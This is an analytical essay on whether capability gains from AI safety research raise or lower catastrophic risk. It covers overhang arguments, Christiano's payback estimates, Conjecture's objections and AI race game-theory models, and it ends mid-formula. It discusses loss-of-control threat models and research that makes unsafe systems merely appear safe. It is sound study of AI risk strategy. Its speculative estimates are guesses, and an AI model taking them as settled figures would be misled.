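# Can the Capability Side Effects of AI Safety Research Be Net Beneficial?

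## What a capability side effect is, and how it could help or harm

Research that aims to make artificial intelligence safer often makes it more capable as well. Adversarial training is a modest example. Researchers developed it because small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network fail. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that an image classifier names the wrong object. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging alterations while the network is learning, and the network learns to answer correctly despite them. This makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and training them takes considerably more computation. But Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, note that other researchers found that adversarial training improves the overall performance of pretrained language models.

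That improvement is a capability side effect, a gain in the general ability or usefulness of AI systems that comes from research aimed at safety. This one was small, and Hendrycks and Mazeika saw little room for further gains of this kind. Others may be much larger, and researchers argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Whether such gains are welcome depends on the net effect, meaning the change in total risk from the safety gain, the side effect and their later consequences. The debate centres on the risk of catastrophe, either because people lose control of powerful AI systems or because someone uses them to do harm on a very large scale.

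A capability side effect counts only for the difference it makes to what others can do, and how soon they can do it, compared with what would have happened had nobody done the research. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and several co-authors built Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with a moral label on each action, to test whether an agent behaves decently while it plays. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, they changed a widely used software library so that the language model GPT-2 produced text faster. They acknowledged that this contributed to general capabilities, but judged that it hardly mattered because other tools already gave similar speedups.

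### The rule against general capability gains

The usual advice to safety researchers is to avoid such gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who call them "capabilities externalities", gave the best-known version of this advice. By general capabilities they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making over many steps. They illustrate the point with a figure that compares three models on a safety measure and on general capabilities. Model A is the baseline. Model B scores higher than A on safety but not on capabilities, and Model C scores higher than A on both.

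They argue that greater capability has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage if it acts destructively or someone directs it to. B is therefore a clear improvement on A, but it is unclear whether C is, and they do not claim that C is more dangerous than A. They conclude that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capability, and that the more cautious among them should aim for no general capability gain at all.

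The reason for the rule is that ordinary research already improves some safety measures. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in their training. A researcher who simply trains a more accurate classifier can therefore report progress on a safety measure, even though the field's ordinary work would have produced that progress anyway. Some methods improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for these. They ask researchers to measure and report both quantities.

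The rule also changes which goals look attractive. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend work on calibration and honesty instead. They have a similar worry about training on user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them on summaries and code will tend to become smarter.

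Hendrycks and Mazeika answer two objections. Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important safety problems are already open, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Other research teams say that they have the purest motives and should therefore race to build strong AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead over the whole field is "highly dubious", and that spending the same resources on safety might reduce risk more than even a secure lead would. Both replies are good reasons not to set out to advance capabilities, but they apply much less to the harder case, in which a capability gain is a by-product of useful safety work.

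The rule also has a gap, because benchmarks of general ability do not measure everything that makes a system attractive to buyers. A model that behaves predictably is easier to sell than an erratic one with the same test scores, and sales bring investment. Model B could therefore have its own side effect that the figure would not show.

### Order and speed

The thinking behind the rule predates modern language models. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies will never be fully effective, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps which comes first. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines, sensors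 and diagnostics before biological weapons. The EA Forum's entry *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, since on this view the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they arrive.

A historical example makes this plausible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. He suggests that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European arrival in the Americas. He builds on Sandbrink and colleagues' *Differential technology development* (2022), which generalises from low-emission energy, a case in which governments and firms reduced the risks from some technologies by bringing others forward.

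Applied to AI, the principle seems to favour model B, which moves safety ahead of capability. But people who agree on the principle can disagree about what it recommends. Bostrom himself used it in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help against other threats, for instance by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether the classification just follows whatever danger people are worried about at the time. He adds other cases on which well-informed people disagree. For example, a missile shield looks defensive, but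 many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's planned shield would make an American first strike more likely.

Sandberg's conditions for the strategy point to the same weakness. It works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, as a seat belt does. It works badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to foresee, and general AI capability is about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

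### How a side effect could reduce risk

One claimed benefit is a shift towards a safer paradigm, a way of building AI that is easier to understand, oversee or correct than others of the same capability. Sandberg notes that the technology that arrives first often attracts the investment and sets the standard for later ones. If so, a capability gain confined to an easily overseen design could draw the whole field towards that design. Christiano (2023) makes a related argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* about language-model agents, which pursue a task over many steps by calling a language model. He holds that sharing information about what these agents can do lowers risk significantly, even if it brings more investment into machine learning. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one writer instead expects developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement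 learning, which rewards the final result and leaves the steps in between opaque. A gain for the safer design does little good if developers then abandon it, so the benefit depends on whether that forecast is right.

Another argument is that capability side effects could reduce an overhang, which is a stock of unused inputs or easy improvements that could later turn into a sudden jump in capability. Suppose an easy trick would make every language model markedly better at using tools. If someone finds it while models are weak, the world adjusts to a moderate improvement. If nobody looks until models are nearly dangerous, and then many well-funded teams look at once, that trick and a dozen others may arrive within months. Early discovery would then make later progress slower and smoother, and some researchers have guessed how many days are gained later for each day lost now. The argument fails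 to the extent that early successes attract new money and people, who then find other improvements sooner than anyone otherwise would have.

The remaining benefit depends on which developers are ahead. In 2002 Bostrom treated developments that strengthen offence and defence equally as neutral, but made an exception for those by countries "we identify as responsible". The case for safety-focused developers applies the same reasoning to companies that say they put more weight on preventing catastrophe than their competitors do. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders say they started the company because they thought the impact of AI might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. According to a second-hand account from a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the LessWrong copy of that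 statement, an employee had said the company wanted to stay near the front so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. A side effect that keeps such a company competitive lowers risk if the company actually behaves differently from the rivals it displaces.

### How a side effect could raise risk

The most obvious harm is shorter timelines, meaning less time until AI systems are powerful enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Lost time hurts some kinds of preparation more than others. Many teams can study a finished model's behaviour in parallel, and more money can fund more teams. Other safety research has to happen in sequence, because someone must find the right concept before anyone else can build on it, and hiring more people can speed it up only so much. Legislatures and regulators are also slow. If the sequential work is the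 bottleneck, a side effect that brings powerful systems two years closer is very harmful, however much parallel research it makes possible. But if a rival would have published the same method four months later, the method can't have shortened timelines by much more than four months.

The other harm is racing, in which developers move faster or spend less on safety because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition among the pressures that lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. A side effect can add to that pressure without adding much to anyone's technical knowledge, because competitors and investors learn from a successful product that a market exists. The LessWrong commenter had this worry about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose local race seemed to him to be speeding up both hype and progress. The same release that keeps a safety-focused company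 ahead also makes its rivals hurry to match it.

### Why the sign stays open

A little notation separates two claims that people often run together. Let *s* be the fall in risk from the safety gain itself, *b* the further fall in risk that comes through the side effect, and *h* the rise in risk that comes through the side effect. Moving from model A to model C then changes total risk by

*h* − *s* − *b*,

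while moving from A to B changes it by −*s*. Model C is safer than A whenever *s* + *b* is greater than *h*. It is safer than B only if *b* alone is greater than *h*.

For example, with the invented values *s* = 3, *b* = 1 and *h* = 2, the research behind model C lowers risk by 2, so it was worth doing. But its side effect was harmful, because the same safety gain without it would have lowered risk by 3. Someone who defends the research as good on balance and someone who says its side effect made things worse can therefore both be right.

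Knowing that a method has a capability side effect therefore doesn't tell us whether that side effect is net beneficial. The harm may be close to zero because others were about to make the same discovery, or the benefits may exceed it. Naming a benefit isn't enough either, because the side effect has benefits whenever *b* is above zero, even if *b* is far smaller than *h*. Researchers whose careers gain from capable models also have a motive to stop the analysis once they have found a benefit.

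The terms also depend on each other. Adversarial training made image classifiers safer but less accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that most real-world image classification doesn't use it. A safety method that nobody adopts has an *s* near zero. If companies will adopt a method only if it makes models more useful, then model B is not a realistic option, and the fair comparison is between C and A.

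### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody can measure the net effect with a controlled experiment, because that would need two copies of the world, one with the research and one without. Researchers cannot keep a control group of companies unexposed to the research, because published methods reach everyone and employees take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs. The outcome is also hard to measure because it is the probability of an event that may happen once or never. Even if a piece of research doubled the risk from 5% to 10%, a decade could still pass without a catastrophe.

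Researchers can study parts of the sum. By testing models before and after applying a safety method, they can measure the size of the side effect, but not its effects on the world. Mathematical models of races show under which assumptions a change in the lead makes developers less careful, and experiments can check whether people who fear falling behind act as the models assume. The historical record of investment, product releases and company conduct shows how developers reacted to past gains, but not what they would have done otherwise. Trials in which AI systems do safety research bear on *b*, since more capable systems might produce enough research to make up for some of the lost time. Only informal estimates are attempts to add up the whole sum, and they rely on judgement to fill the gaps.

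## Informal estimates of whether faster progress now buys time later

The idea that faster progress now can mean slower progress later started as an argument about computer hardware. Some AI researchers had predicted human-level AI by extrapolating the falling price of computing. As Shulman and Sandberg (2010) summarise their reasoning in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and the software will follow within about two decades of that, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060.

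But the software might be the hard part. Hardware would then keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right program, and whoever found it could immediately run huge numbers of copies. If someone found the program early, when one copy still needed a very expensive machine, further growth would have to wait for more machines. Sandberg concluded in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that if AI does set off an explosion of progress, an early one will probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

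Writers soon called the unused computing power an overhang. The phrase "hardware overhang" appears in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post warning that the first human-level AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about "computing overhang" in a 2012 chapter on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom explained it to a general audience in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). They imagined AIs spreading across the world's cheap hardware until they outnumbered humans, and perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

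Critics doubted that such a stock would ever build up. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed spare hardware, and the written material that a new system could absorb, among the reasons to expect a sudden jump. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading group's discussion of the book, one reader replied that researchers had probably used up both already, and that each could give only one boost. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly objects that Bostrom's scenario requires AI researchers to "leave money on the table", since anyone with a promising system would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get.

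That objection works when developers can see that more hardware would help. It is weaker for improvements that few people are looking for, which are the subject of the later version of the argument.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a case for early work on agents in his 2023 essay on sharing information about capabilities. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on making language models larger. He argued that if they spent only millions on building agents out of those models, and agent design mattered a lot for performance, there would be a large overhang. He compared the neglected improvements to dry tinder, and argued that working on agents early would use them up before the rush of investment he expected later.

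He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later on, a payback fraction of 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that, for technical safety research, a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, and in many cases much more, because researchers would have systems much closer to the dangerous ones to study and many more people would be working on the problem. He expected the difference to be even greater for policy, because governments seem to respond to what AI systems can already do.

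Christiano didn't write a formula, but his two numbers fit a simple one. Take the value of a day now as 1. Let *p* be the payback fraction and *v* the value of a later day. A day of acceleration costs one day now and returns *p* days worth *v* each, so

net value = *p* × *v* − 1.

| Payback fraction *p* | Value of a later day *v* | Net value of one day of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
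| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0 | any | −1 |

Christiano's central guesses imply that acceleration exactly breaks even. It breaks even when *v*, the value of a later day relative to a day now, equals 1/*p*, where *p* is the payback fraction. If *p* were 0.1, later days would need to be worth ten times as much as days now. At the top of his range for *p*, each day of acceleration is worth almost a day of extra time now. At the bottom, it is a pure loss however valuable later days are. He called himself ambivalent about whether the net effect was good or bad, but leaned towards a small benefit because he thought *v* might be well above 2.

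The fraction varies by kind of progress and can be negative. Christiano reasoned that it must average zero across all kinds, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by exactly a day. Fields with little investment should be above the average, because money can expand them quickly later, and heavily funded fields should be below it. He put software progress above zero and improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware well below. A negative fraction means acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. With *p* at −0.5 and *v* at 2, for example, a day of acceleration is equivalent to losing two days.

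By contrast, if AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Christiano therefore thought that the speedup from most AI investment in 2023 would be partly offset by slower progress later. The size of this offset depends on the source of the speedup, so it is hard to give a single number for a safety method, which might both improve how agents use tools and persuade a company to fund a new chip factory.

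Both numbers also change over time. In an early 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post that criticised his views, Christiano said that faster progress had probably switched from helping to hurting around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world would have reached the 2023 level of capability by about 2018, with the easy improvements already gone and more time to respond. By 2023 many more people were preparing for the risks, so losing a day did more harm than before. He thought further acceleration was probably harmful by then, though less so than it would seem without counting the time gained later, and he admitted that he might turn out to be wrong in hindsight.

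Even for agents, where he thought the case was unusually good, he strongly discouraged people from speeding up progress to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined them would change little. The formula leaves this out because it gives the value of a day of acceleration, not how many days a person's work adds or what else that person could have done. The formula is more useful for judging the side effects of safety research than for choosing a career.

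Nobody has measured *p* or *v*, and Christiano presented both as guesses. His value for *v* depends on how safety research works. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) is largely sequential work that extra people can't speed up, in which case *v* might be close to 1. Christiano disagreed and said that Soares had offered no real evidence. Christiano also considered the possibility that a small group of altruists does most of the useful policy research and works no harder as the danger approaches, which would make later days not much more valuable than present ones. He found this implausible because the quantity and quality of policy work had risen as AI improved.

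Critics on LessWrong disputed *p* instead. One argued that the estimate depends on guessing what will limit safety and capabilities progress at each stage on the way to powerful AI, and that nobody can guess this reliably. He also thought that computing power already far exceeded what a powerful AI would need, so delay could hardly make the hardware overhang matter more. Another pointed out that the success of large models had led chipmakers to design hardware specially for them, which benefits every later developer. Early progress can therefore make later progress faster, which would lower *p*, possibly below zero.

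### Conjecture's objections

The most direct attack on the overhang argument is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published in February 2023. The post came some months before Christiano's essay and responded to his earlier defence of research on RLHF and to similar arguments. Conjecture held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) should regard faster public progress towards it as obviously bad. It allowed that exceptions might exist, but said they needed overwhelming evidence.

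Conjecture first disputed the excuse that somebody else would soon make the same discovery. It argued that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so ideas that looked obvious could go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, had found the trick well before most researchers knew of it. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to do it, and the models became more capable. In Conjecture's view, the delay had slowed progress drastically.

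Christiano read the same history differently. He said that several people had independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it caught on when models became good enough for it to work. On his account, the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. Earlier publication would have brought real progress forward if models were already good enough during those years, but otherwise it would have made little difference. Conjecture replied that chain of thought also had an indirect effect, because it made models more impressive to outsiders and so attracted customers and money.

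Conjecture objected to the overhang argument itself, on the grounds that nobody can separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. In its view, researchers who try to extract everything existing systems can do are simply advancing capabilities faster. They have no theory of which discoveries are safe with which model, and a trick that is harmless on one model becomes part of the next.

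Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that this was no rebuttal, because Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang means finding a capability. He had claimed that finding it has a benefit as well as a downside. Shah is right about the logic, but Conjecture's point about ignorance still matters for the estimate. If researchers can't tell an easy improvement that others would soon have found from a deep one that would have taken years, they don't know whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.

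Another disagreement is about whether AI could have developed along different paths. In Christiano's arithmetic, the path is fixed and only the speed of progress varies. Conjecture thought that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had helped to determine the path by turning the field towards ever larger general-purpose models. It suggested that researchers might otherwise have concentrated on symbolic programs, or on many small models that each solve part of a problem, and that some of these paths would have been safer. If an early gain can change the path, its main effect may not be on timing, and no value of *p* would capture that effect.

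Conjecture also argued that capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it. Shah replied that his colleagues felt pressure the other way, from a community that admires safety work and from discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity. Both points have some merit, since a researcher at an AI company can feel both pressures, but having a motive to find an argument doesn't make the argument wrong.

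In *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, posted that April, another writer defended acceleration with the example of John von Neumann, who helped build the first nuclear weapons and later advocated mutually assured destruction. The writer credits that early work with preventing a large nuclear war. The example is a poor guide to the later benefits of early AI progress. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that building the bomb sooner made one less likely, and nuclear stability came from rival powers deterring each other, which has no obvious counterpart in a safety method that makes models more useful.

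### Does an early gain compound?

Conjecture's remaining argument was that capability gains compound. It drew capability as an exponential curve, with a second curve that started slightly higher. The gap widened over the years, and the higher curve reached the level of a lethal AI much sooner. Conjecture concluded that a small push today could bring catastrophe forward by a lot.

Shah objected that the push in the drawing was not small, because it removed between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe. He thought a real discovery would have to be something like getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing budget to have that effect. Another commenter quotes him in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* as saying "Exponentials are memoryless." Moving an exponential curve to where it would have been a year later makes every later milestone arrive exactly one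 year sooner.

The algebra supports him. Shah and his critics did not work out the figures that follow, but they come straight from the two growth laws that the thread discusses. Suppose capability *C* grows at a constant rate *g*, starting from *C*₀, so that

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(*gt*).

Capability reaches a dangerous threshold *C\** at time *T* = ln(*C\**/*C*₀) / *g*. Now let a discovery multiply capability by *m*, once, at any time before the threshold. The new arrival time is

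*T*′ = *T* − ln(*m*) / *g*.

This expression does not include the date of the discovery. If capability doubles every four months, a 5% gain brings the threshold forward by 4 × log₂(1.05) months, or about 8.6 days, whether the discovery comes five years or five weeks before the threshold. The absolute gap in capability between the curves widens, but the time between them stays the same.

Conjecture supported its view with an investment example. A discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion, growing at 20% a year, is worth about $12.4 billion after ten years, but only about $5 billion by the same date if it is made five years later. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same fixed amount at both times. An extra $2 billion is 10% of a $20 billion field, which saves about six months at 20% annual growth, but only 1% of a $200 billion field, which saves about 20 days. So an early gain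 does more harm if it adds a fixed amount, but its timing makes no difference if it adds a fixed percentage, such as making training 5% more efficient. Most technical methods look more like the second case.

Exponential growth is only one possibility. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that compounding might matter if growth were hyperbolic, which means that capability grows faster the more of it there is, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. A simple version is

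d*C*/d*t* = *kC*².

The solution shoots up towards infinity at a definite date, and the time left until then is 1/(*kC*). Multiplying *C* by *m* therefore divides the time left by *m*, which removes a share of

1 − 1/*m*

of it. For a 5% gain the share is about 4.8%. With 24 months left, the gain costs about 1.1 months. With 6 months left, it costs about 0.3 months, or roughly nine days. An early gain is now four times as expensive as a late one of the same size.

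There are reasons to take the hyperbolic case seriously. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the argument that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, better software could produce still better software at an increasing speed, even with fixed hardware. Growth might then look exponential for years and become faster than exponential near the end. In that case, judging a side effect by the current growth rate would underestimate its harm.

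Shah's practical advice still works in both cases, though. He suggested estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, and counting that as the time lost. In the hyperbolic example, with 24 months remaining, the field would have needed 1.1 months to get 5% better on its own, and the gain shortens the remaining time by the same amount. This holds for any growth law in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. Compounding then adds no further loss, because the estimate already includes it.

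In both curves, progress continues from its new level as it would have done anyway, so none of the lost time is recovered and *p* is zero. Time is recovered only if progress has to wait for something else to catch up, such as chip production or the training of new engineers. Christiano gave this reason for thinking that making AI look better a year sooner would bring powerful AI forward by only about half a year.

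The strongest version of Conjecture's worry is that an early gain can also raise the rate of growth. Suppose again that capability doubles every four months and the threshold is 24 months away. A one-off 5% gain brings the threshold less than nine days closer. But if the gain attracts enough investment to raise the growth rate itself by 5% permanently, the threshold comes 1.1 months sooner, about four times the effect. A minor improvement that makes a product popular could therefore bring the threshold closer than a larger one that nobody outside the field notices.

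There is little direct evidence on whether gains slow later progress. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts described unpublished work in which a large advance in a technology seemed to leave the later rate of progress unchanged, which would put *p* near zero. He warned that the data were limited and that nobody had run rigorous statistics on them.

### When an overhang is worth closing

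A commenter who had joined OpenAI said that closing an overhang would be clearly good under two conditions: someone is extremely likely to close it eventually, and closing it early has no lasting effect on what comes afterwards. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations lead people to invest sooner, if people gain extra insights from having longer to use the new capability, or if the overhang is the only remaining obstacle to AGI.

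He imagined a button in a world where powerful AI is certain to arrive in *X* years. Pressing it makes half of the remaining capability research happen at once. All progress then stops for *X*/2 years and afterwards resumes on its original track. Powerful AI arrives on the same date, but the world has had *X*/2 years with more advanced systems to study. In the formula, *p* is 1 and the net value is *v* − 1, which is positive as long as later days are worth more than present ones. At the other extreme, the overhang is the only obstacle, so closing it brings powerful AI immediately and gains no time later.

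The commenter concluded that people who can't be confident about these conditions shouldn't close an overhang. Shah objected that this amounted to forbidding anything with a negative effect, however large its benefits. The commenter then withdrew the strong version of the claim and said only that the benefit is usually much smaller than the harm, but gave no figures.

Under the formula, acceleration can be beneficial even if the commenter's conditions are uncertain or fail to a moderate degree. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that others would have found the improvement in time. If they would have, 70% of the acceleration comes back and extra investment makes the remaining 30% permanent. If they would not have, nothing comes back. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and acceleration breaks even when a later day is worth about 1.8 days now. The benefit disappears quickly as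 the conditions weaken. If the chance falls to 50% and only half of the acceleration comes back, *p* is 0.25 and a later day must be worth four days now for acceleration to break even.

### Adding up many small gains

Conjecture worried that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the small accelerations would add up. Christiano answered with an estimate of the total, in another comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He used three quantities:

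- *A* is the number of researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI as a fraction of all AI researchers. He took 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one counts.
- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, compared with the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10, because safety research is only one of many things that reduce risk and lose time when AI arrives sooner.

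Multiplying the three puts the harm from side effects at between 1% and 10% of the benefit from safety research. Christiano thought the true figure was nearer 1%, partly because capability research accounts for less than a third of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest comes from better chips, experience with products and newly trained engineers. He also thought that if researchers gave up 30% of possible safety topics to avoid side effects, they would lose far more than 30% of the value, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

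*A* × *B* is the share of capability progress that comes from safety research, which is between 0.1% and 1% on Christiano's numbers. All the side effects of a year's safety research would then bring powerful AI forward by roughly a third of a day to four days.

Christiano acknowledged that the result depends heavily on *B*. He said that many people in the safety community put *B* nearer 1, and that some put it nearer 10 for the alignment work they consider good. A *B* of 10 means that a good alignment researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much as they would if they were trying to. If *B* is 1, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. If *B* is 10, the harm is one to ten times the benefit, and side effects should decide which projects people choose.

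Some of these combinations can't be right. If *A* is 10% and *B* is 10, then safety researchers produce as much capability progress as the entire field. A small group of unusually productive researchers could still have a *B* of 10, but an average over all safety researchers would hide them. One very influential method could advance capabilities more than a thousand papers that AI companies don't use. The estimate is therefore better evidence about a typical safety project than about the few methods that companies adopt widely.

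Christiano also separately considered measuring what AI systems can do and publishing the results, which can attract investment and show developers where to improve. He estimated that the benefits of this work are five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration, though he called this a wild guess. He reasoned that it corrects dangerous underestimates of AI systems among governments and within AI companies, while the people pushing hardest for progress already know roughly what the systems can do. His estimate rests much more on the value of accurate information than on any later slowdown that offsets the acceleration.

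### If alignment is very hard

All of these estimates assume that safety research makes AI at least somewhat safer. Another LessWrong writer asked what happens when it doesn't. He distinguished what an AI system can do from how well people can get what they want from it. Safety research improves the second almost by definition, which makes systems easier to sell and release.

Developers may hold back a dangerous system because its failures could ruin it as a product, as would happen if a house-cleaning robot occasionally killed a baby, or because they fear for their own lives. Safety research weakens both reasons. Developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, with the rest falling on other people and future generations, so they will accept more risk than society should.

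Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Without further research, it puts the chance at 30% and holds the system back. Safety research then removes the visible failures, the company's estimate falls to 8%, and it releases the system. If the estimate is right, the world now faces an 8% risk that it would not have faced while the system stayed unreleased. If alignment is much harder than the company realises, and the research has fixed only the failures that testers could see, the real chance may still be 28%.

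The writer thought the danger was greatest when alignment is very hard, developers don't know it, and safety is all-or-nothing, so that a nearly safe system fails as badly as an unsafe one. A modest amount of extra research is then unlikely to solve the problem but quite likely to make a system look ready. If safety instead comes in degrees, every improvement reduces the harm somewhat. Extra research is most valuable if the problem is moderately difficult, because it might then make the difference between failure and success.

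The mechanism depends on developers holding back systems that look unsafe. If competition would make them release a system despite an estimated risk of 30%, the research lowers the risk and does no harm through this mechanism. The argument is therefore strongest for cautious developers, whose decisions respond to safety evidence, and weakest for reckless ones. It also applies to model B, which gains nothing in general capabilities.

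Christiano had met similar arguments and thought that they often obscured the real disagreement. He said that when people call a piece of safety research harmful on balance, they usually believe that it doesn't produce safety, so it would be a waste even if it didn't speed up AI progress. That is a fair complaint about many disputes over side effects, but useless research and research that leads a company to release a dangerous system are different problems, and only the first would be solved by the researchers switching to more useful work. The LessWrong writer also recommended continuing safety research while its value is uncertain, because ending a research programme is much easier than starting one.

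## Race models and an experiment on falling behind

Christiano's calculation expresses a side effect as a number of days and treats developers' behaviour as fixed, but developers react to each other. A company that gains an advantage may become more careful because its lead allows it to, while a rival that falls behind may start taking less care. Researchers can study these reactions with game theory. They write down each developer's options and payoffs, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

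Much of this work follows the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

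Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

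*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The formulas for this case and for two others, in which teams know more, give the following disaster probabilities when *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
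| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*. The closer the second team is, the less care the strongest team takes.

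A capability side effect can therefore raise or lower risk by changing the gap between the first and second teams. If only the leader benefits, the lead grows and the leader can take more safety precautions, but if only the second team benefits, the lead shrinks and safety falls. A method that adds the same amount to every team's capability leaves the gap and the risk unchanged. The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't count any harm from every team arriving sooner.

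The value of *µ* matters too. When it is small, the teams' capabilities are close together, and taking slightly more risk is enough to win. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about this, but suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This may be the best argument for side effects that can be drawn from race models. In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose a new safety method also makes systems more useful, so that a unit of safety lowers the score by only *k* units, with *k* below 1. The score becomes *c* − *ks*. Dividing by *k* doesn't change who wins, and it gives *c*/*k* − *s*, which is the original race with *µ* replaced by *µ*/*k*. For two ignorant teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, a *k* of 0.8 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.625 and lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 37.5%.

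This extension isn't in the 2013 report, and it assumes that only teams that take the precautions get the capability gain, which may not be true of real methods. If teams can copy the part of a method that improves capability and leave out the part that improves safety, taking precautions puts a team at the same disadvantage as before.

### When a safety gain outweighs the capability gain

In that model, safety is equally hard to achieve at every level of capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop this assumption. Each firm buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and splits it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. In their formulas *p* and *s* stand for performance and safety, not for the quantities those letters stood for earlier:

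*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

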